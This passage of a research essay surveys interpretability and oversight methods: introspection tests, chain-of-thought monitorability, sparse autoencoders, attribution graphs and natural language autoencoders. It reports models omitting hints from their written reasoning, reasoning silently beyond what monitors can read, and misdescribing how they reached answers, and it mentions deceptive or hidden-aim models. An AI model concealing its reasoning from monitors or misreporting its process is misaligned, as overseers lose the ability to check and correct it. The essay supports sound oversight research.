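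Later experiments suggest that models detect that something is odd more readily than they identify what it is. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two of the largest openly available models. Qwen3-235B detected the injection in up to 54% of its coherent answers, depending on where in the network it was made, but named the right concept in at most 14%. When it named a wrong concept, it guessed "apple" three-quarters of the time. At one of the more convincing settings, it also claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands.

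Models may not be introspecting even when they detect an injected thought. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had reproduced Lindsey's result often reported injected thoughts in these trials too. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injected thought. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

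A model's answers can also understate what its activations contain. Lederman and Mahowald examined trials in which the models denied noticing anything. They found that an injection often made the middle of the network favour "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly, but later stages suppressed the signal. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found a similar weakening in all three models it tested. So inspecting the activations may reveal something that the same model denies when asked.

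A model that can detect when its processing is unusual might be useful as an alarm. But the investigator examining job applications needs to know what role age played in an ordinary decision, and these experiments give little reason to think a model could report this accurately.

### When the model becomes the teacher

People decide what to ask in all these experiments. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose giving the model part of that job. With *agentic interpretability*, the model takes the initiative in a long conversation, works out what the user does and doesn't understand, and adapts its explanations to fit. They contrast this with *inspective* interpretability, in which researchers examine the system's internals themselves.

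Their example is a language model that also plays superhuman chess. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, name a strategic idea that no human has used, and set puzzles that lead the player towards it. To test the lesson, researchers would ask the player whether the idea applied in new positions and compare the answers with the model's. If the model's answers weren't available, they could check whether the player's results improved. Both tests are in the spirit of Michie's standard for ultra-strong learning, because the explanation counts only if a person can use it.

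This is a proposal, and one difficulty, which Kim and colleagues accept, is that models often don't know why they do well on some tasks and badly on others. They suggest that the person and the model find out together, with the person proposing hypothetical cases and the model answering them. But no two conversations will go the same way, which makes it hard to compare methods or repeat a result.

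They also warn that the approach relies on a cooperative model. A conversation designed to suit one learner will leave things out, and a deceptive model could choose what to leave out. They think inspective methods may be better suited to high-stakes uses. They imagine combining the two by questioning a model while altering its internals, as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with evidence the researchers could see for themselves.

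Testing the student's predictions would expose a model whose lessons were generally wrong, but would be much less likely to expose one that taught everything accurately except the one behaviour it was hiding, because the student would still get nearly every answer right.

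## Do more capable models write down less of their reasoning?

Whether a language model has to put its working into its chain of thought depends on how many steps the problem takes.

To produce each word, a model passes numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use results from lower layers, for the current word or any earlier one, but not from higher layers. Suppose a model has 100 layers and must answer in one word. However long the question is, a calculation in which each step needs the result of the last can pass through only 100 layers. If the model writes 500 words first, each of them goes back in at the bottom of the stack, and the calculation can pass through as many as

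$$100 \times (500 + 1) = 50{,}100$$

layers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* concludes that on sufficiently hard problems, a model of this kind must use its text as working memory. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, make the argument precise. They define *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest computation a model can do without an intermediate step that people can interpret. If a problem needs a longer computation than that, some of the working has to go into the text.

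A model can do short computations without writing them in its chain of thought. Marking down an applicant for being 55 takes little computation, so a model can do it without mentioning age, even while it writes several paragraphs about experience. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence of how a model solved a long problem than of what swayed a simple judgement.

### Planted hints

The first evidence of such omissions came from models that wrote out steps only when prompted to. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern, or told them that an authority favoured a particular answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), these cues systematically swayed the answers but did not appear in the written steps. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also did not mention the position of the stockings.

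In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought unprompted. They gave each model multiple-choice exam questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user favoured one answer. When a hint changed the answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it.

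Young then ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Hints changed about 10,000 answers. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its number of weights did. Three ways of classifying the same chains of thought gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

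How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An overseer who tested it only with harmful hints would greatly overestimate how complete its written reasoning is.

Copying a hinted answer takes hardly any calculation, so a model can do it without writing about it. These experiments therefore measure what models tend to write, which is partly a result of training. They can't show how much of a hard calculation a model leaves out.

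Some answers also match a hint by luck. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, give the example of a model that guesses at random among four options when it has no hint. With a hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses. It then gives the hinted answer $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 85\%$ of the time, and the hint is responsible for 0.80/0.85, or 94%, of those answers. But an investigator who sees only that the rate rose from 25% to 85% can be sure of a smaller share:

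$$\frac{0.85 - 0.25}{0.85} \approx 71\%$$

So a chain of thought that omits the hint may accurately record a lucky guess. Guan and colleagues allow for this by giving full marks for detection if a reader finds signs of the hint's influence in the text for at least 71% of these answers.

### Model size and length of reasoning

That reader is another language model, called a monitor. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI use it to measure *monitorability*, which is how accurately a monitor can predict a property of a model's behaviour from its output. This is less demanding than fidelity to the whole process, because the text need only reveal that property. Their score multiplies the share of cases with the property that the monitor correctly identifies by the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly identifies, so a monitor that tossed a coin would score 0.25.

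Some of their tests check whether a model's chain of thought shows how it solved a problem. One problem describes a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres before it disintegrates. Muons have an average lifetime of two millionths of a second. Dividing the distance by the time gives a speed faster than light, so anyone who gets the right answer has almost certainly used relativity. When a model answers correctly, the monitor checks its chain of thought for any of the three valid methods that experts listed.

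Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' list may be incomplete, since a future model might invent a theorem that makes another method possible. This is a serious limit for an overseer of a superhuman system, because the monitor might mark reasoning as missing when the model had written it down but used an idea that no expert had listed.

Guan and colleagues found that most leading models were fairly monitorable, and more so when they reasoned for longer. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that the less faithful texts were longer. Guan and colleagues compared a model with itself at different reasoning settings, and a higher setting gives it more room to write about everything. Among answers at one setting, the longest texts may include those in which the model had to justify an answer it had taken from a hint.

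To study the effect of size for *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a series of models with up to a hundred times as much computing for *pretraining*, the initial training to predict the next word. They then gave all the models the same *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for successful answers. The paper reports that a small model reasoning at length could roughly match a large one reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. A larger model does more calculation for each word it writes, so more of its reasoning can happen in its activations. Choosing the smaller model takes more computing and slightly lowers performance, a trade-off OpenAI calls a *monitorability tax*. The result is only suggestive, because the researchers trained each model once and the medium-sized one was well off the trend.

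### Hard problems with no visible working

A more direct approach is to forbid a model from writing down any reasoning and see how hard a problem it can still solve. The AI Security Institute did this with mathematics problems, measuring difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix Tech (凤凰网科技). The limit for models the institute had tested before was about 6 minutes.

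These figures show that a problem can take a person a long time and still need no written working from Astra. Astra didn't necessarily go through 40 minutes' worth of a student's steps silently. It may recall a result that the student has to derive, or examine at once several possibilities that the student tries one at a time.

A separate analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), shows how uncertain such estimates are. It used 37 sets of tasks, and its main estimate came from the 31 that require very short answers. The usual method fits a curve of success against the time people need and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. This gave 3 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5 and two and a half hours for Astra. The Astra estimate is enormously uncertain because the model got at least 98% on ten of the sets and there were too few longer tasks to show where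 it would start to fail.

The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The estimate fell to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. A commenter fairly objected that Astra might well solve about half of real tasks lasting two to four hours. But removing the sets that Astra had nearly mastered still gave about 9 minutes, three times the figure for GPT-5.5, even though removing them probably makes the estimate too low.

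The improvement is also uneven across tasks. Without visible working, Astra solved 77% of the competition mathematics problems, compared with GPT-5.5's 39%, and 78% of the chess puzzles, compared with 34%. The gain on sudoku was much smaller, from GPT-5.5's 25% to Astra's 31%. Astra's halfway point was about 24 minutes for competition mathematics but about 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle. An overseer would therefore need to know the halfway point for the task at hand, rather than a single time for all reasoning without writing.

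Text can also help a model without recording its reasoning. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each question, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers were the same for every problem, so they couldn't contain intermediate results. They presumably helped by giving the network more places to calculate in parallel.

Astra's ordinary chains of thought have also become less informative. This is a separate finding, because a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its working when allowed to. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI documentation that describes a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of these chains of thought compared with previous models. Astra's monitorability score was significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths, so shorter outputs alone don't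 explain the drop.

### Is this like an expert's practice?

In Ericsson and Simon's account, an expert's steps become automatic with practice. Similarly, a model that has improved at mathematics may do steps in one pass through its layers that a weaker model has to write out.

Interviews recovered much of what the colonoscopy teachers had left out. OpenAI similarly showed a model the question it had been given, its reasoning and its answer, then asked it follow-up questions, such as whether it had made meaningful use of a hint. This helped the monitor, especially when the model had first reasoned only briefly. Most of the improvement came from the model's new chain of thought, and less from its reply. The results are preliminary, and the model, like Nisbett and Wilson's participants, may still be inferring what it probably did.

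Overseers of AI also have an advantage that medical educators lack, because developers can keep a model's earlier, less capable versions. If an earlier version had to write out its working, an overseer can still run it and read the text. This helps only with problems that the earlier version could solve, and the later version may have learned a different method.

### Does capability itself cause the trend?

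The strongest evidence that more capable models write down less of their reasoning comes from *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026). Among OpenAI's models, those with lower perplexity after pretraining, meaning they predicted text better, also tended to reason better without a chain of thought. Wang, Low and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale towards more intelligent systems. The LessWrong writer draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the same correlation in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. Better prediction is one of the main aims of pretraining, so developers can't easily give it up to keep the written reasoning informative.

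Some of the change may come from design instead. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the maximum amount of unwritten step-by-step reasoning that a model's design allows. Ordinary training after pretraining doesn't affect this limit. Among models with public weights, it mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. If silent reasoning has improved quickly in models like these, they must be making better use of the layers they have. Astra may be different. According to press reports that draganover cites, it is a *looped transformer*, which sends numbers through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. Looping would raise the limit directly, and a developer could choose not to use it.

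The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. OpenAI tracked two of its largest training runs in 2025 and found that monitorability rose at first and then changed little. But in an experiment that Young describes, Chen and colleagues rewarded models during training for exploiting hints. The models used the hints more, yet mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Rewarding only the final answer evidently doesn't ensure that models write down what led to it.

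Developers can also train for informative text. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a stage that rewards chains of thought for having high *mutual information* with the model's output. This is the amount by which reading the text reduces uncertainty about the output:

$$I(\text{text}; \text{output}) = H(\text{output}) - H(\text{output} \mid \text{text})$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits. If a model answers yes half the time, a reader starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If the text always makes one answer 90% likely, 0.47 bits remain, so the text has supplied 0.53. Monitorability improved in all three models that the researchers had chosen because their chains of thought had become less monitorable. In models without this damage, the training made unsafe responses easier to predict and the text more relevant to the final answer.

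More capable models seem better able to reason silently, at least with current development methods, and how much of their reasoning they write down when they don't need to depends heavily on training. Training like Bakker and Anwar's can improve what models write without reversing the growth in their ability to reason silently. High mutual information also doesn't guarantee that the text describes the model's process, because a text that only stated the answer early would score highly too. A developer who wanted a model that needs to write out its reasoning would have to use a smaller or shallower one and accept the monitorability tax.

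## How much can be read from a model's internals?

A model that solves a problem without writing anything down still has to calculate the answer in its activations, which researchers can record, alter and replay.

Neuroscientists can record far less of a brain's activity than researchers can of an AI system's. Scanners measure blood flow in blocks of tissue that each contain very many neurons, and the signal lags neural activity by seconds. Electrodes can pick out single neurons, but they reach at most a few thousand, and researchers can usually use them only in patients who need brain surgery anyway. An AI system's activity is easy to record but hard to interpret.

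### Splitting activations into features

Each number in a language model's activations usually helps represent many concepts, as in the networks Smolensky described. The standard explanation is *superposition*, which means that the model represents more concepts than it has numbers to store them in, so the concepts overlap. For example, two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a page. Three arrows 120 degrees apart are easy to distinguish if only one is present at a time, so two numbers can represent three concepts that seldom occur together.

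A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that tries to undo this overlap. It has a dictionary of directions $d_1$ to $d_m$, called *features*, with many more features than there are numbers in an activation. It approximates each activation $x$ as

$$\hat{x} = b + z_1d_1 + z_2d_2 + \dots + z_md_m$$

where $b$ is a fixed starting point and each $z$ is the amount of one feature, usually zero. Training adjusts the dictionary, and the rule that sets the amounts, to make

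$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_m)$$

as small as possible on average. The first term penalises inaccurate copies and the second penalises using a lot of features at once. As in Queloz and Beckmann's formula, $\lambda$ sets how much simplicity counts compared with accuracy. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a typical case in which each activation has 2,304 numbers and the dictionary has 73,728 features, with about 160 of them active at a time.

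The features come out of training unnamed, so a person or a language model reads the passages that activate each one most strongly and writes a label for what they have in common, such as "Texas".

### Tracing an answer

A list of active features tells an investigator what the model is representing at one point, but not how one feature leads to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed *attribution graphs* to show this. They work as follows:

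1. Researchers train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate what the model's neurons do in every layer. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the largest one had 30 million features.
2. They put these features in place of the neurons, run a prompt and record which features are active, on average 235 for each word or word fragment. Wherever the imitation falls short, they add an "error node" to make up the difference.
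3. They calculate how strongly each feature pushes on each later one, by multiplying the first feature's activity by the weight of the connection between them.
4. They remove the features and connections that matter least to the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
5. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
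6. They go back to the original model, suppress or replace a group of features, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the imitation, not the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. According to the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step reasoning was only part of what happened.

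### How Claude added 36 and 59

The same researchers traced how the model adds 36 and 59. It used two main kinds of path at once. One estimated the size of the answer, going from "something near 36 plus something near 60" to "the sum is near 92". The other dealt only with the last digits, using what amounts to a memorised table in which 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

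The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. The reply was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same features as before, with no sign of the method given in the reply.

The model's reply is a valid justification, since carrying the 1 does prove that the answer is 95, but it wrongly describes how the model reached that answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to do sums as training adjusted its weights to produce correct answers. Nisbett and Wilson's participants similarly explained their judgements with theories they had picked up from other people.

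The example therefore supports both the pessimists and the optimists. The model could add but could not say how, yet researchers found its method without its help and could test what they had found. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the approximate size of the sum but taken the last digit from 9 plus 9. The account is still incomplete, because suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should by the same logic have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91.

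Inspection also revealed uses of addition that nobody would have thought to ask about. The "6 plus 9" feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model was predicting when an observation would end. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of a journal. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995, and the model was using addition to predict it. An investigator who only questions a model has to guess which factors to vary, as with the applicants' ages, but one who inspects it can find a feature active where she didn't expect it.

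Addition is an unusually favourable case, though. The researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature was active. The model's method was unfamiliar, but it used concepts everyone has, namely last digits and rough sizes. A superhuman system might use an unfamiliar method built from concepts people don't have.

### How much do the methods cover?

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the share is hard to quantify precisely. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even in those the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They warn that using the method and finding nothing wrong with a model would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

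Some of the failures come from activity that the features miss. The 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku reproduced the work of its neurons with an error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues got the error down to about 11.5% on a smaller model with 18 layers. But when they replaced that model's neurons with the features and left out the error nodes, its most likely next word matched the original model's only half the time, on prompts chosen to leave out the easiest words. When they gave Claude a scrambled-letter request for password-stealing software, error nodes made up nearly all of the graph for the scrambled words, so they couldn't trace why the model refused.

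Other failures come from the design of the graphs, which take as given the model's *attention*, the mechanism that determines which earlier words it draws on. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose B. The graph showed that it chose B because B was marked internally as the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as the answer.

Adding more features reduces the error but makes each feature narrower, so the theorems on complete descriptions are not the only obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude would complete with the word "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. With a larger set of features, people have to read more of them to see a simple pattern.

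A low error doesn't guarantee that the features are the right ones either. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four kinds of sparse autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The best recovered 43%. Missing rare features is a particular problem for an overseer, who may care most about behaviour that a model shows only rarely.

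### Google DeepMind's practical test

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether sparse autoencoders could do anything useful that simpler methods could not. They tested this on detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised with tricks absent from the detector's training data. They compared the autoencoders with a *linear probe*, which multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and gives a yes or no. Researchers set the weights using examples that people have labelled.

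The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new tricks. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's copies of the activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost useful information. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders at several tasks for which the autoencoders had looked promising.

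Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, fairly objected that even a perfect set of features might not make a better detector, so doing worse on this test doesn't show that the features are wrong. A linear probe also explains very little, since it can flag a request as harmful but doesn't show what about the request made the difference. The DeepMind team did find autoencoders helpful for exploring their data. The features revealed that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. But if an overseer already knows what to look for and has labelled examples, the team's result is a good reason to use a probe.

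### Translating activations into sentences

Reading an attribution graph takes training and usually an hour or two, and the method doesn't always work. More recent methods use a language model to describe activations in words.

An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a mixture of tasks. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that in 600,000 of the roughly one million training examples, the oracle had to give the words just before or after the point in a text where the activation came from. MATS, a research programme that hosted part of the work, reports that the best oracles matched or beat earlier methods of reading activations on all four practical tests, and were the best method of any kind on three.

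That training may also be their main weakness. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that oracles often succeeded by paraphrasing the nearby text, which an overseer could have read anyway. Their other answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and when asked for details they gave confident, made-up answers.

A question can also suggest its own answer. *Natural language autoencoders* avoid this by describing an activation without being asked anything in particular. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the *verbalizer*, reads an activation and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the *reconstructor*, sees only these paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Training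 rewards the verbalizer for text that lets the reconstructor succeed. The score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{average squared error of always guessing the mean activation}}$$

so 1 is a perfect copy and 0 is no better than guessing the average. For three Claude models the final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

The method has already helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The verbalizer repeatedly described the user as actually Russian, well before the model wrote any Russian and before anything in the prompt suggested it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

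### How do researchers check the translations?

The reconstruction score is the easiest check, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out a basic flaw in it. The reconstructor needs text that identifies an activation, and text can do that while misdescribing what the activation does. Similarly, "the man in the red hat" can pick out the right person in a room even if the hat is orange.

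*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on one publicly available model. The reconstructor turned competing descriptions into activations, and the test measured which came closest to the real one. The verbalizer's description came closer than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the competitor was the same description with one claim changed to something false, the original came closer only 60.2% of the time across 35 cases, which is hard to distinguish from chance with so few cases. The original descriptions may also have contained mistakes, which would make the comparison less clear.

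Researchers can also check descriptions against the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer made false claims at a substantial rate, though usually with the right theme. For example, given a passage on Korean history, it might name a book on the subject that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more often true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. However, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that in other models, unsupported details increased as the descriptions became more useful. Changing the training signal curbed the increase.

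A stricter check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "grab it", the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model wrote a line about a mouse or a house instead.

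Some tests use models that hide something the researchers already know. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models that had learned to conceal a particular word. It recovered the word for most of them by describing how their activations differed from the original model's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents look for the hidden aim of a model trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the aim without seeing the model's training data, while adding a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help.

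Descriptions of what a model believes are much harder to check. On 10 of 16 standard tests, the verbalizer's output suggested in more than 5% of cases that Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested. On 7 of those 10, nothing the model wrote suggested this. These signs became rarer, or at least no more common, when researchers made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that something simpler than a belief, such as a response to artificial-looking prompts, would produce the same pattern. An overseer who wants to know whether a model will behave differently in use needs to know which explanation is correct.

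### Do the labels impose familiar concepts?

People name features themselves or have language models that learned from people name them, so the names will be human concepts whether or not they fit. In the addition study, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought, from examples of text, that the "6 plus 9" feature meant "the sum ends in 5". They discovered the mistake only because they could test every sum, and they ask how much worse the errors must be for dozens of similar features related to refusing requests.

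A more worrying result comes from Korznikov and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on real activations but forced every feature to stay close to a random starting direction. Written labels predicted when these features would be active almost as well as they did for normal autoencoders (0.87 against 0.90). The constrained autoencoders were also just as good at making targeted changes to the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72). A feature can therefore have a sensible label and affect behaviour in the expected way without being one of the units the model uses.

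The labels can still be useful, even if they divide up the model's activations arbitrarily. When the researchers replaced the activations they had labeled "Texas" with those labeled "California", the model answered "Sacramento". They had chosen the labels before running the test. Whatever the model's true units are, something in those activations functioned as "Texas".

The objection is more serious for systems with concepts that people lack. A sparse autoencoder can find a feature that nobody can name, and researchers have extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero without starting from human labels. A verbalizer, however, has to describe everything in English. Its training also starts with summaries that another Claude model wrote when asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases. They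 also raise the possibility that some information in activations can't be put into words. For example, a model with a secret trigger may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other methods can detect it.

### Who explains the explainer?

Cheng's worry that every explainer needs another to explain it also applies to verbalizers, because they are themselves large neural networks that nobody fully understands.

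The regress stops wherever an overseer can check the verbalizer's text against other evidence. The researchers who followed up the Russian answers could read the faulty examples in the training data. In another case, a tool returned a deliberately wrong answer of 492 to a sum, and Opus 4.6 reported the correct 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this.

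The verbalizer's own reconstructor is a much poorer check. The two are trained together, and both start as copies of the model they describe, so they may miss the same things that model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer might be honest about a model that was hiding something, because its reward depends on conveying as much of the activation as it can. But Šekrst and Geld's point applies here too, since the verbalizer could convey enough to identify the activation and still omit or misdescribe the hidden part.

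So the regress remains a problem for statements that nobody can check independently, including many about what a model intends. An overseer could judge the verbalizer by its accuracy on statements that can be checked, but it often gets details wrong, and accuracy about what a text says is weak evidence of accuracy about a plan. A verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it can fill gaps with plausible guesses.

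Simpler tools leave less room for guesswork. A linear probe only multiplies and adds, and a test like the Texas swap relies on what the original model does next. Overseers can use a verbalizer to suggest possible explanations and reserve the slower tests for the most important ones. Those tests take hours of skilled work per prompt, so overseers can run them on only a tiny share of a widely used model's answers.

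## Can people learn what a superhuman system knows?

Michie wanted a machine's explanation to make people better at the task, which is a harder test than sounding clear. The explanation doesn't have to be in words, since people also learn from worked examples. Four of the world's best chess players have taken a test of this kind, to see what they could learn from Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero.

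AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. Like KataGo, it combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero shares many concepts with human players. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes to recover familiar chess ideas from the network's activations. Some of these ideas were simple, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, while others, such as king safety, came from the code of Stockfish, a chess program whose developers had written them in. Many of the probes worked on positions outside their training data. The researchers also fitted an equation that used the pieces each side had left to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning. As AlphaZero trained, the weights in this equation moved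 towards the piece values that beginners learn from books.

This supports the idea that different learners find the same concepts, but only up to a point. As AlphaZero became stronger, its activations first matched Stockfish's assessment of threats more closely and then less closely. Most of the patterns McGrath and colleagues found in the later layers remain unexplained. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in another grandmaster-level chess network. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50 to 65% accuracy. A concept that a simple probe can't find may still be there in a more complicated form.

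Some of AlphaZero's move choices may also not be worth learning. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times from different random starting points and looked at a well-known opening in which Black has two good replies that many experts today consider equal. Two of the trained networks gave one reply a probability of more than 85%, and the other two gave the other reply a similarly high probability. Anyone who had studied just one of these networks might have wrongly concluded that the reply it chose more often was better.

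### Finding concepts that people lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for useful concepts that human players did not have. They treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations, represented by a list of numbers $v$. They measured how much of the concept a position contains with the weighted sum $v \cdot z$ of the activations $z$, as a linear probe does.

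They started from the lines of play that AlphaZero considers when it looks ahead. If it prefers one line to another, there may be a concept that the preferred line contains more of at every step. The researchers therefore had a computer find the $v$ that makes

$$\lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{as small as possible, such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \geq v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

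Here $z_t^{+}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ are those after $t$ moves of a worse one. $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in $v$. Keeping this sum small pushes most of the numbers to zero, so the concept depends on only a few of AlphaZero's activations. As written, a list of zeros would meet every condition, so a working version must also require some minimum difference between the lines. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something.

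This is a *convex optimisation* problem, so a solution that no small change can improve is also the best overall, and computers can find it reliably. The researchers added conditions from worse lines that branched off from later positions in the preferred line to reduce the chance of finding a meaningless direction.

Most of the resulting directions were useless, and two filters removed them. The first tested whether another program could learn the concept:

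1. The researchers collected other positions in which the same $v$ distinguished AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one.
2. As a student they took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version about the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions.
3. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest.
4. They trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to see how much any good teaching would have helped.

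Students that trained on a concept's own positions improved much faster. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each $v$ twice, first from the main directions in AlphaZero's activations for its own games, and then from the main directions for grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games was consistently more accurate. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. This filter can only show that a concept is missing from the games people play, so an idea that grandmasters understand but seldom use might also pass.

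### Four grandmasters take the test

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles on three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the rounds before and after the teaching, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

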